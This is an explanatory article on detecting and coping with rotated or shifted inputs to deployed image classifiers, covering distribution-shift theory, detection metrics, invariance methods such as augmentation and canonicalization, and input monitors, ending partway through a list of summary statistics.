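# Monitoring deployed image classifiers for rotated and translated inputs

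## Why a rotated or shifted image counts as distribution shift

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "bus", "cyclist" or "empty road". It learns from a training set of labelled pictures, and people can rely on its accuracy only while the pictures it receives in use resemble that set. A monitor is a second program that runs alongside the classifier and checks whether the incoming pictures still resemble the training set.

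Suppose a city runs an image classifier on a camera above a road junction. A contractor replaces the bracket and remounts the camera with a 15-degree tilt. The frames still arrive at the right size, and the classifier still labels each one, since it has no label for a tilted image. Some of those labels may now be wrong, but the traffic office has no correct labels to check them against. The same problem arises when a new cropping step shifts the content 20 pixels to the left, or when a batch of phones stores portrait pictures on their side. A *geometric change* is any such rotation or translation (a displacement without turning) of the image content.

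The buses and cyclists are the same as before, so it takes some argument to show that the data have changed.

### What happens to the pixels

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, write a geometric change as a map from old pixel positions to new ones. Put the point (0, 0) at the centre of the picture. A rotation by the angle $\theta$ followed by a translation by the offset $(\delta u, \delta v)$ then moves the pixel at $(u, v)$ to the position $(u', v')$, where

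$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

A rotation by 15 degrees moves the pixel at (10, 0), ten steps to the right of the centre, to about (9.66, 2.59). A translation by three pixels to the right then moves it to (12.66, 2.59). The pixel grid has only whole-number positions, so software interpolates. Bilinear interpolation, which Engstrom and colleagues use, sets each new pixel to a weighted average of the four old pixels nearest to the point it came from. This averaging smooths fine texture slightly, so the image changes in sharpness as well as in pose.

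Rotation also moves the corners of the image outside the frame, where they are cropped, and leaves empty wedges along the edges. Engstrom and colleagues fill the wedges with black or, in a variant, with a mirrored copy of the adjoining content. They limit rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to roughly 10% of the image's width or height, but found that a classifier can still lose up to 30% of its accuracy when the angle and shift are random. Rotating a square image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees only rearranges the pixels on the grid, so nothing is cropped and no wedges appear. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) use these rotations for that reason in *Benefit of Structured Representations*.

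The remounted camera records real road and sky right into the corners of the image, whereas rotating a picture in software leaves black wedges there. A monitor that does well on software-rotated pictures may do so partly because it detects those wedges. The formula also describes only a camera that rolls about its line of sight. If the bracket leaves the camera pointing lower or further to the left, the content shifts roughly as it would under a translation, with some perspective distortion that the formula leaves out.

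### When the distribution changes

Let $p(x)$ be the training distribution, which states how likely each possible picture $x$ is among pictures of the kind that the classifier learned from. Write $g$ for a geometric change and $gx$ for the picture that results when $g$ acts on $x$. If every incoming picture now passes through $g$, the pictures follow a new distribution $q$. A given picture turns up under $q$ exactly as often as its untransformed version turned up under $p$:

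$$q(x) = p(g^{-1}x).$$

The equation is exact for quarter-turns. For other angles, interpolation and cropping add further differences. The two distributions are the same only if $p(gx) = p(x)$ for every picture $x$, meaning that the transformation leaves the training distribution unchanged. Otherwise, the geometric change is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution of pictures in the set used for comparison and the distribution in deployment.

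Rotation causes no distribution shift if the images are already equally common at every orientation. Upright street photographs are far from meeting this condition. They have sky at the top and road at the bottom, so a picture with the sky on the left is rare under the original distribution $p$ but common under $q$, the distribution after a quarter-turn. A drone that photographs car parks from straight above while flying in every direction does meet the condition. Rows of cars that run from corner to corner are as common in its pictures as rows that run from side to side, and turning the camera by 15 degrees in its mount leaves the distribution unchanged. A view from above is not enough, because the condition depends on the pictures and how people collected them. An archive of aerial photographs that always puts north at the top has preferred directions, at least because the shadows fall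 the same way.

In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) contrast a baseball, which appears in photographs at any angle, with a coffee mug, which mostly stands upright with its handle at the side. To measure this difference in a dataset, they split the dataset in two, rotate each item in one half by a rotation chosen at random from a set, and train a small neural network to tell the halves apart. This is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Its result is the network's accuracy on items it wasn't trained on.

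An accuracy of 50% means that the network found no difference. For quarter-turns, the maximum accuracy is 87.5%, because choosing randomly among 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees leaves a quarter of the "rotated" half unchanged. Even a perfect network can recognise only the other three quarters of that half, so its overall accuracy is (100% + 75%) / 2 = 87.5%. Lawrence and colleagues came close to this maximum on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

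Hölzl and colleagues ran the same test on nine image collections, with each image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Aircraft photographs scored 87.6%, which is within sampling noise of the test's ceiling. Microscope images of tissue scored 50.2%. Tissue slides have no upright orientation, so monitoring them for quarter-turns would detect nothing. Neither team tested overhead photographs. If their headings really do vary, they should score close to the tissue slides, and operators who are unsure can run the test on their own images.

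The same condition applies to translations. Photographers and people who prepare datasets centre their subjects, so moving the image by a few pixels usually produces a different distribution. This may or may not cause the classifier to make more mistakes. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, gave handwritten digits a wide empty margin and found that translations left a classifier's accuracy unchanged while rotations lowered it. Both are distribution shifts, but only the rotation is a *harmful shift*, meaning one that lowers the accuracy of the classifier in use.

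### Whether the correct label survives

Most researchers would call the tilted junction camera a case of *covariate shift*, in which the pictures change but the correct label for any given picture does not. In symbols, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label $y$ given the picture $x$, stays the same. Kozyra and Reinert name changed sensors and changed preprocessing as typical causes. Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, give the example of an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures deteriorate with age. Covariate shift is usually contrasted with *semantic shift*, a change in what the pictures show, such as the appearance of a class absent from training. This would happen when the first electric scooter crosses a junction whose classifier has no label for scooters.

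The boundary between covariate shift and semantic shift is not always clear. In their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) list a degrading sensor mounting as a cause of covariate shift, but a change in camera angle, which alters the orientation of the objects in view, as a cause of semantic shift. A loose bracket on the mounting could also change the camera angle, so the same fault could fall under both categories. Under the review's own formula for covariate shift, the changed angle is covariate shift too, provided that $p(y \mid x)$ does not change.

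Rotation can change $p(y \mid x)$, in which case the shift is not purely covariate. For example, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. Suppose a camera above a conveyor belt reads a digit off each parcel, and someone remounts the camera upside down. An array of pixels that used to come from a parcel marked 9 now comes from a parcel marked 6, so the correct label for the same pixels has changed. Identifying the digit requires knowing the camera's orientation as well as the pixels.

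Lawrence and colleagues take the contrary view in a footnote. They treat 6 and 9 as distinct digits that merely look similar, and they cite classifiers' high accuracy in separating the two. If every handwritten 6, when rotated, keeps some feature that no upright 9 has, perhaps a slant in the stem, then the two digits never produce identical pixel arrays, each array keeps its own label, and the shift remains covariate. This is an empirical claim that may well be mostly true of handwriting, but it cannot be true of a printed typeface in which the 9 is a 6 rotated by 180 degrees. Lawrence and colleagues also grant that the task becomes much harder when the digits appear at random orientations.

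The correct label also depends on the job. The parcel company wants the number somebody wrote. A program that transcribes what a person would read off the screen should answer "9" for the inverted 6, so for that program the correct label for a given image doesn't change.

Whether an image keeps its label depends on both the class and the transformation. *Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance*, a 2022 paper on statistical tests for symmetry, gives the example that a mirrored 8 is still an 8, but a mirrored 3 is no longer a 3. Similarly, a quarter-turn clockwise changes a left-turn arrow on a road sign into a straight-ahead arrow, while a blank red disc keeps its meaning at every angle. Translation can also make a label invalid by pushing the object out of the frame. Kozyra and Reinert added a wide margin so that no part of a digit would be lost this way.

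Covariate shift describes the junction camera's case well, because a bus tilted by 15 degrees is still a bus. The description can become inaccurate when angles are large, when classes differ only in orientation, or when offsets are big enough to cut content off.

### New compared with what?

A distribution shift is a difference between two distributions. The operator chooses one of them by choosing the *reference set*, the images against which a monitor compares new ones. The training data is the obvious choice, but many developers do not train on the images as collected. They use *augmentation*, in which the software randomly alters each picture at every training step so that the classifier sees many variants of it. In one training scheme, Engstrom and colleagues rotate each picture by a random angle of up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10%; in another, the limits are 40 degrees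 and 13%.

An image is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is not drawn from the reference distribution, so whether a rotated image is OOD depends on the reference chosen. Suppose the developers of the junction classifier trained it on upright pictures with random tilts of up to 20 degrees either way. A frame tilted by 15 degrees is OOD relative to the raw pictures, since none of them leans that far, but in-distribution relative to the augmented pictures, which include tilts of 15 degrees and more. The raw set suits an operator who wants to know whether the bracket has moved. The augmented set is better for checking whether the classifier is receiving pictures unlike any it trained on.

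Engineers in safety-critical fields have a third standard, the *operational design domain*, which is the stated set of conditions, such as a range of camera angles, that a system is designed for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate it from the training distribution because people write the domain down as a specification, while the distribution comes from the data they gathered, so in theory the two can differ. If the specification for the junction camera allows 10 degrees of tilt, a frame at 15 degrees violates it, even if the training data included many such frames.

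### Familiar content in an unfamiliar pose

Some would object that this stretches the term OOD too far. They would reserve it for new content, such as a picture of a sofa given to a classifier of dog breeds, or an insect species that nobody had photographed before. A rotated bus is still a bus, and its correct label is among the classifier's classes, so rejecting it as OOD seems wrong. Techapanurak and Okatani concede much of this, writing that detecting a change in the pictures of known classes is "not precisely OOD detection".

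Researchers study rotated and shifted images as distribution shift because the operator needs to know whether the model can make a meaningful inference about each image. A classifier can fail on familiar content in an unfamiliar pose, just as it can fail on an unfamiliar object such as a sofa. The unfamiliar pose may be worse for the operator, because a stray picture of a sofa is only one image, whereas a tilted camera affects every frame until someone straightens it.

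The reply justifies monitoring for geometric changes because they can make a model fail, but it does not justify treating every detected change as a failure. Dario and colleagues describe a model's *scope* as the set of inputs on which it is acceptably accurate, and note that a model may succeed on some out-of-distribution images and fail on some in-distribution ones.

### One picture or a window of pictures

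Techapanurak and Okatani point out that a monitor has to judge the sofa from a single picture, but can and should use many pictures together to detect the deteriorating camera, especially when the quality declines gradually.

*Single-image detection* means deciding whether each image on its own is OOD. *Window-level detection* means deciding whether a group of recent images differs in distribution from the reference set. The same anomaly scores can be used for both. Kozyra and Reinert score each image and flag it if its score exceeds a threshold that only a chosen fraction of held-out training images exceed. They also average the scores over a whole test set to get one score for the set.

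Averaging anomaly scores over many pictures can reveal a change too small to detect in one. Suppose a slight tilt raises the average score by half a standard deviation, and the scores follow a bell curve. A randomly chosen tilted picture then scores higher than a randomly chosen upright one only about 64% of the time. But the average over 100 independent pictures varies only a tenth as much as a single score, so the same tilt shifts it by five of its standard deviations. Consecutive frames from a fixed camera are nearly copies, so 100 of them may carry only as much information as ten independent pictures. Averaging also delays detection, because enough pictures must first be collected, and it can miss rare events, such as the one user in a thousand whose phone stores a picture sideways.

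Whether images count as shifted from a reference set can depend on whether the monitor tests them singly or in windows. For the classifier trained with random tilts of up to 20 degrees, a single frame tilted 15 degrees is unremarkable against the augmented set. A window of 25 frames all tilted 15 degrees the same way is unusual, because tilts in the augmented set are spread evenly to both sides and the average of 25 rarely strays more than about 5 degrees from zero. A window-level monitor that can detect tilt would therefore correctly raise an alarm about frames that a single-image monitor correctly accepts one by one.

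### Where a monitor reads and how researchers score it

Monitors can be grouped into three kinds by the data they use. An *input monitor* uses only the incoming images or their metadata, not the classifier's computation. It might compare the images' brightness patterns with those of the reference set, or read the orientation tag that a phone attaches to a file. An *internal-state monitor* uses the activations of the classifier's intermediate layers, which are the numbers the network computes between the pixels and the label. It may measure how far these activations are from those produced by training images. An *output monitor* uses the predicted labels, the probabilities, or the confidence, which is the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted label. Dario and colleagues find established methods of all three kinds.

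According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency also distinguishes in its guidance between monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", meaning the model's internal encoding of the scene, during operation. The third is needed because an image can look valid and the model can give a confident answer even when the internal features that should support the answer are missing.

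Researchers mostly compare single-image monitors using two figures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a shifted image scores as more anomalous than a normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing; the slight tilt in the example above gives 0.64. FPR95 (false-positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of normal images that set off the alarm when its threshold is set to catch 95% of shifted images.

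Take ten normal and twenty tilted pictures with these anomaly scores:

| Pictures | Scores |
|---|---|
| 10 normal | seven score 1, two score 3, one scores 6 |
| 20 tilted | one scores 2, five score 5, fourteen score 8 |

Pairing each of the 20 tilted pictures with each of the ten normal ones gives 200 pairs. The one tilted picture with a score of 2 scores higher than seven normal ones. The five with a score of 5 each score higher than nine, which adds 45 pairs, and the 14 with a score of 8 each score higher than all ten, which adds 140. The tilted picture has the higher score in 192 of the 200 pairs, so AUROC is 0.96. To catch 95% of the tilted pictures, or 19 of the 20, the alarm must sound at scores of 5 and above. One of the ten normal pictures scores above 5, so FPR95 is 10%.

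The second figure is more worrying for an operator. At that alarm level, a camera that sends 10,000 normal frames a day would set off about 1,000 false alarms, even though the AUROC of 0.96 looks excellent. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise developers to write the requirement for a detector as a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, because "a robust OOD detector" is too vague to test against. For a window-level monitor, the natural measures are how many images it needs to detect a change and how often it raises an alarm over a window with no change.

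## The case for making the classifier insensitive to rotation and translation

When an alarm sounds for the tilted junction camera, the traffic office still has no correct labels. Until a technician straightens the bracket, the staff can only discard the classifier's output or accept its errors. Some researchers therefore prefer to improve the classifier itself by aiming for *invariance*, which means that its output stays the same when its input undergoes a given transformation. If a classifier labelled a bus correctly at any tilt, nobody would need to detect the tilt. The value of this approach depends on how much accuracy ordinary classifiers lose on rotated and translated images, and how much of that loss the known remedies recover.

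### How much accuracy a geometric change costs

In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues measured the accuracy of classifiers on pictures rotated by up to 30 degrees and translated by about 10%. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). In the random test, they applied one randomly chosen transformation from that range to each picture. In the worst-case test, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal offsets and five vertical offsets, and counted a picture as correct only if the classifier labelled every version correctly.

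| Dataset | Unchanged pictures | Random transformation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 94% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 61% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 63% | 31% |

The worst-case column assumes an attacker who can pick a different transformation for every picture. A loose bracket tilts every frame by the same amount, so the random column is the better guide for the junction camera. That column averages over small and large tilts, however, and accuracy would probably be below the average for a camera stuck at 30 degrees. Rotation lowered accuracy more than translation did. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 68% with random rotations alone and to 73% with random translations alone.

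The worst-case test shows that the angles at which a classifier fails on a given picture do not form one continuous range. It may mislabel the picture at a small angle, get it right at a larger one and fail again beyond that, so a successful test at 30 degrees doesn't show that 10 degrees is safe. The loss of corners when a picture is rotated doesn't explain the errors either. When Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested on pictures with a black margin, so that no content left the frame, random transformations still lowered ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 47%.

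Much smaller movements matter too. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a very slight camera turn by cropping a 224-by-224-pixel window from a 256-by-256-pixel picture and then moving the window by one pixel. They tested several networks, including DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, and OpenCLIP, which learned to match two billion pictures with their captions. For about 40% of the pictures, some one-pixel shift significantly changed the network's representation.

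That figure measures how often the representation changed, not how often the label was wrong. The representation is the list of numbers from which a final step derives the label. Shifman and Weiss counted it as changed if, after the shift, a different picture was the most similar among 1,300 others of the same class. Labels changed much less often. At least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the label for about 7% of pictures with DINOv2 and 15% with OpenCLIP, and a randomly chosen one-pixel shift did so for about 2% and 6%, respectively. The loss of accuracy is even smaller, because some of those changes replace a wrong label with the right one.

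Larger training sets have reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025) rotated ImageNet pictures by random multiples of 45 degrees. Accuracy fell from 73% to 49% for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and from 79% to 59% for a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and relates them to one another. For CLIP, which like OpenCLIP learned from captioned pictures, it fell only from 77% to 67%.

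Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, show a similar weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels and, separately, rotated them by 30 degrees either way. At least one of the shifts changed the answer for 19% of pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. At least one of the two rotations changed it for 15% and 16%, respectively. A single shift changed 7% to 8% of answers. If the correct answer stays the same, at least one of two differing answers is wrong. Both models are now old, and the sample was only 560 pictures. But *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-2B, a small newer model, changed its answer for over a third of pictures under at least one of a set of mild perturbations.

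*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for recent models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro named the main object correctly in all 200 test photographs at rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. But the test was easy. The models chose from seven objects, and each prompt showed the original photograph beside the rotated one, so a model could have answered from the original alone. An operator whose camera sends only tilted frames can't rely on this result.

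### Why convolution does not guarantee invariance

A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole picture. If a bus moves three pixels to the right, so do the filter's responses to it. A final layer that averages the responses over all positions should then produce the same label wherever the bus is, but in practice other parts of the network prevent this.

One of them is *strided sampling*. To save computation, many layers keep only every second response. Suppose a filter responds strongly at one place in a row of eight:

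0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0

Keeping only the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers drops the 8 in fourth place and leaves 0, 0, 0, 0, so the feature is lost. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the 8 moves to fifth place and the layer keeps 0, 0, 8, 0. Here, a one-pixel shift determines whether the later layers receive the feature. Engineers call this effect *aliasing*.

Smoothing the row before sampling helps. If each number becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the single 8 becomes 2, 4, 2. Sampling then keeps 0, 2, 2, 0 from the original row and 0, 0, 4, 0 from the shifted one. These have the same average, so a final averaging layer gives the same output for both. But networks also contain nonlinear steps between the layers. A step that set every number below 3 to zero would erase the first sampled row and leave the second intact. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and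 Soudry, 2025) therefore treats nonlinear steps as a source of aliasing alongside sampling.

Vision transformers have further problems. They usually cut the image into a fixed grid of patches, so a one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. Most also add a position code to each patch, which makes what the network detects depend on its location in the image.

Image borders cause problems in both kinds of network. When a real camera turns, part of the scene leaves the frame and new content enters, and a sliding filter can't compensate for that. Many networks also pad the image with zeros so that filters can work at the edge, which makes them respond differently to a feature near the border than to the same feature in the middle.

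These mechanisms have little to do with rotation, which convolution does not protect against. A filter that responds to vertical edges does not respond to horizontal ones, and the network learns filters for sideways buses only if its training pictures include such buses, which they rarely do. Singhal and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to "photographer's bias", the tendency of pictures from the internet to show their subjects upright.

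*What DINO saw* (2026) used DINOv2's features to assign a class to every pixel of a picture, turning or shifting the features back into place before scoring. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. It was 0.76 for both untouched pictures and pictures shifted with wrap-around, but 0.46 after a quarter-turn. A variant without position codes did no better, at 0.44, so the codes can't be the main cause of the drop. The training pictures are the likelier cause.

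### Training on transformed pictures

If too many of the training images are upright, the obvious remedy is to augment them with random rotations. Engstrom and colleagues found that random augmentation worked well on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy under random transformations from 61% to 91% and worst-case accuracy from 3% to 59%. The results on ImageNet were disappointing, so they tried two further methods.

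In *worst-of-ten training*, the software makes ten randomly transformed versions of each training picture, runs the classifier on all ten and trains only on the one with the largest error. This requires ten forward passes through the network and one backward pass, compared with one of each in ordinary training, so training takes about six times as long.

*Voting* does not change how the classifier is trained. The software makes several copies of each incoming picture, rotates each copy at random by up to 15 degrees and translates it at random by up to 5%, then classifies them all and returns the most common label. The computation needed to classify each picture grows with the number of copies.

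| ImageNet classifier | Unchanged pictures | Random transformation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-ten training | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-ten training with voting | 74.9% | not reported | 56.5% |

Random augmentation lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by ten points, and the classifier did better on transformed pictures than on unchanged ones. Perhaps a level picture without black wedges had become an unusual input, since nearly every picture in training was tilted. The voting results support this guess. Voting over slightly tilted copies of each unchanged picture raised the same classifier's accuracy from 66% to 72%.

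Worst-of-ten training avoided this drawback and left an accuracy gap of only three points between unchanged and randomly transformed pictures. That is the best argument for fixing the classifier first when the operator is worried about moderate tilts but not about an attacker. Training takes six times as much computation, but this happens only once, and the classifier runs as fast as before. Voting is harder to recommend by itself. With the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, it lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures from 93% to 80%, because the copies were tilted in ways the classifier had never learned to handle.

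Training helps mainly with the transformations the developer included, and even differences that seem trivial can lower accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on rotated pictures in which the wedges left by rotation were black, then tested it on rotated pictures in which the wedges were filled with mirrored content. Accuracy under random transformations fell from 91% to 88%, and worst-case accuracy fell from 60% to 41%. A remounted camera produces neither kind of wedge, so developers can imitate its frames more closely by rotating a larger picture and cropping the training image from its middle.

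Developers also have to choose the range of angles for augmentation. Even the 40-degree range that Engstrom and colleagues tried doesn't cover a phone picture stored on its side. They could include every angle, but Singhal and colleagues cite earlier findings that a badly chosen range lowers accuracy for some classes and that classes with few examples gain less robustness from augmentation.

Evidence on such training for vision-language models is limited. Mithila (2026), in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, reports complete rotation invariance after fine-tuning one model on 24 samples, which are too few to support a general claim.

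### Building the symmetry into the network

Training makes invariance likely on images similar to those in the training set. Designers of symmetric architectures want the network's operations to guarantee invariance on every image.

Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt a vision transformer for this purpose. Before each sampling step, their network removes the fine detail that sampling would distort, as the smoothing did in the row of eight numbers. It increases the resolution before each nonlinear step, then filters the result and reduces the resolution again. It has no position codes, and instead of comparing patches, as is usual, it compares feature maps, the grids that record how strongly each feature is present at each place. To compare two maps, the network multiplies them place by place and adds up the products. When the picture shifts, both maps shift with it, so the same products occur in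 different places and the sum doesn't change.

The redesign barely reduced accuracy, with the larger of the two new models scoring 81.8% on ImageNet against 82.0% for the original design. A random shift by half-pixel steps left the label unchanged for 99.4% of pictures, up from 89.8%. Worst-case accuracy over a grid of such shifts rose from 71% to 81%. An older method, which adapts the sampling positions to the picture's content, left every label unchanged under whole-pixel shifts but only 94% under half-pixel shifts. The new design requires extra computation for every classification.

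These figures are for *cyclic* shifts, in which columns that leave on the right come back in on the left, which doesn't happen in a real camera. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, an earlier convolutional network that is provably immune to cyclic shifts, with their realistic one-pixel shifts. Its representation changed for about 11% of pictures and its label for about 3%. These results are better than those for DINOv2 or OpenCLIP, but they show that AFC's guarantee doesn't extend to realistic shifts. Michaeli and Soudry likewise found their transformer more robust to realistic shifts than similar models, though not immune.

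Designers can make a classifier insensitive to rotation by applying each filter at several angles and combining the responses. The insensitivity is exact for quarter-turns and approximate for angles in between. Singhal and colleagues object that this approach does not extend to changes of viewpoint in three dimensions, such as when a new bracket leaves the junction camera pointing lower.

### Choosing the view before classifying

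A third group of methods leaves the classifier unchanged and standardises the image first. If the upright and tilted versions of an image become the same standard view, the classifier must give them the same label.

Shifman and Weiss do this for translation. Their software scores every possible crop of a given size with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. The formula need not find the bus. It only has to pick the same patch of the scene before and after the camera moves, and even a random filter will do. Suppose the picture is $n$ pixels wide, the crop is $k$ pixels wide and the shift is at most $\Delta$ pixels in any direction. If the best crop is equally likely to lie anywhere, the chance that no such shift changes the choice is at least

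$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The denominator counts the crop positions along one side that occur in any shifted version of the picture, and the numerator counts those that occur in all of them. If the best crop is one of the shared ones, every version leads to the same choice. With $n = 256$, $k = 150$ and a shift of one pixel, the guarantee is 93%. For the cropping fault that moves content by 20 pixels, the same formula gives only 21%. Actual performance should be better, because the classifier may well label two different crops the same way. Still, the method is better suited to a camera that shakes slightly than to one that someone has moved.

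With DINOv2, crop selection reduced the share of images whose predicted label could change under a one-pixel shift from about 7% to about 1%. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%, depending on the scoring formula. The loss was larger for ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, whose accuracy fell from 83.5% to at best 78.9%, although Shifman and Weiss call the loss negligible for any classifier.

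For rotation, Singhal and colleagues offer FoCAL, which searches for the most typical version of a picture before classifying it. On ImageNet, it makes eight copies of the picture, rotated 45 degrees apart, and computes an *energy* for each, a number that is low for typical pictures. It then sends the copy with the lowest energy to the classifier. To compute the energy, FoCAL uses CLIP to score how well the copy matches each class name, then subtracts half the highest score from the average score. The energy is therefore low when one class stands out clearly. A version that needs more computation includes a second term from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. FoCAL adds noise to the copy and measures the generator's error in predicting that noise, which is usually smaller for typical pictures.

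| Classifier | Upright pictures, without and with FoCAL | Rotated pictures, without and with FoCAL | Rotated pictures, perfect correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3%, 64.4% | 49.0%, 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4%, 72.7% | 58.8%, 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1%, 75.2% | 67.0%, 73.9% | 75.3% |

FoCAL recovers more than half of the accuracy lost to rotation, without retraining. On rotated CIFAR-10 images, CLIP scored 65% alone, 83% with a simpler form of averaging over transformed copies, and 94% with FoCAL.

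But FoCAL sometimes rotates pictures that were already upright, and the accuracy this loses can outweigh the gain on rotated ones. With the ResNet-50, accuracy falls by 8.9 points on upright pictures and rises by 13.4 on rotated ones, so FoCAL improves overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of incoming pictures are rotated. For CLIP, the break-even point is about 22%. A phone service that receives one sideways picture in a thousand would lose accuracy by running FoCAL on every picture.

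Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may consistently choose a bad view. If the energy is lowest for a sideways bus, the classifier will receive a sideways bus at every camera angle. In one comparison, the CLIP energy alone found the correct rotation 69% of the time, and adding the Stable Diffusion term raised this to 90%. The eight rotated copies are also 45 degrees apart, so when a frame is tilted by 15 degrees, none of them is upright and the best available choice is to leave the frame as it is. The junction camera would need copies at smaller intervals.

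That would add to an already considerable amount of computation. The eight-copy version requires about eight times the computation of a single CLIP classification. It took 0.47 seconds per picture on an older graphics card, which could therefore process about two frames a second. Singhal and colleagues estimate that including Stable Diffusion with five noise steps raises the factor from eight to about 56, although the computations can run in parallel.

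### What this leaves for a monitor to do

One job for a monitor is to decide when to run a computationally intensive remedy. Singhal and colleagues propose using FoCAL only on pictures that need it, and they tried a quick check that monitors incoming images by comparing each picture's energy with the energies of its two quarter-turned copies. It separated upright from non-upright pictures with 95% accuracy. If its error rate is the same for both kinds of picture, it would send 500 of every 10,000 upright pictures through an unnecessary search. An operator with a fixed camera can combine the results from many frames before acting, but someone who receives single pictures from many phones can't.

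A classifier trained on tilts of up to 40 degrees still needs a separate check that the camera's tilt is within that range, because training does not provide one. Beyond 40 degrees, the operator has no reason to expect the accuracy measured at smaller tilts.

Some tasks rule out full invariance because the answer depends partly on orientation or position. A classifier that ignored rotation could not tell a 6 from a 9, or correctly answer "Is the squirrel climbing up?", an example from Rosenfeld and colleagues. One that ignored translation could not answer another of their examples, "Is the ball on the left blue?" For these tasks, the remedy is to measure how far the camera has moved and undo exactly that movement.

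Making the classifier insensitive to rotation and translation can, even when it works, hide a fault that the operator would want to know about. If the junction camera slowly sags on its bracket, the classifier will go on labelling the visible buses correctly while the far lane drops out of the picture. It cannot label buses that the camera no longer records, and the traffic office may have little reason to send a technician if it sees only the labels.

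## The case for monitoring the incoming images

If the traffic office cannot tell from the labels that the junction camera is sagging, it needs other evidence. The obvious source is the frames, since they are already tilted when they reach the classifier. Supporters of input monitors go further and argue that a monitor for changes in the images should ignore the classifier altogether.

### Why leave the classifier out

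Dario and colleagues reserve the name "OOD monitoring" for methods that use only the input data, with or without metadata. Most published OOD detectors instead use the classifier's activations or probabilities, so Dario and colleagues put them in a separate category, "out-of-model-scope" monitoring. They make this distinction because a classifier's signals depend on both the picture and how the model interprets it. It is impossible to tell from an unusual signal alone whether the picture is unusual or the model has misinterpreted an ordinary one.

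At the junction, a technician can fix a slipped bracket, but a classifier that misreads normal frames, perhaps because last week's retraining went badly, has to be fixed by its developers. If an alarm is computed only from the frames, the classifier can't have caused it, because retraining doesn't change what the camera records.

Hodge and colleagues use "OOD detection" more broadly, to also cover uncertainty in the model and unsafe outputs. But they too distinguish between errors that arise in conditions for which the developers collected too little data and errors that arise in conditions the data covers but the model failed to learn. An input monitor can detect only the first kind of condition, because images from the second look just like the reference set.

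Monitoring only the images, without using the classifier, also has practical advantages. The monitor can run before the classifier does, so the system can withhold or straighten a suspect frame before anyone acts on a wrong label. If the developers replace the network but keep the same training images, the monitor's reference statistics stay valid. One monitor can also serve several classifiers that share a camera, and it works even when a supplier provides only the classifier's labels. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, add that a separate safety team can develop such a monitor later, without retraining the classifier.

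Ferreira and colleagues nevertheless call this independence a "double-edged sword". A monitor that never examines the classifier has no information about which images the classifier is likely to misclassify. They consider input monitoring effective when the operational design domain is clearly defined and the classifier is reliable within it. The junction camera could meet both conditions if its specification allowed 10 degrees of tilt and tests confirmed good accuracy up to that angle. Without such tests, the monitor can detect that the camera has moved but not whether the movement reduces the classifier's accuracy.

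Some roboticists have tried a compromise, which Ferreira and colleagues call introspection. They use a record of the classifier's past failures to train a second model, which predicts from the images when the classifier will fail. This makes the alarm more relevant, but the second model is specific to that classifier and may need retraining whenever the classifier changes.

### Summary statistics

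The simplest input monitors reduce each picture to a few numbers. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, built one for a drone that looks for people on a landing site. They interviewed experts on machine perception and settled on four properties:

- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1.
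- Saturation is the average strength of colour, on the same scale.
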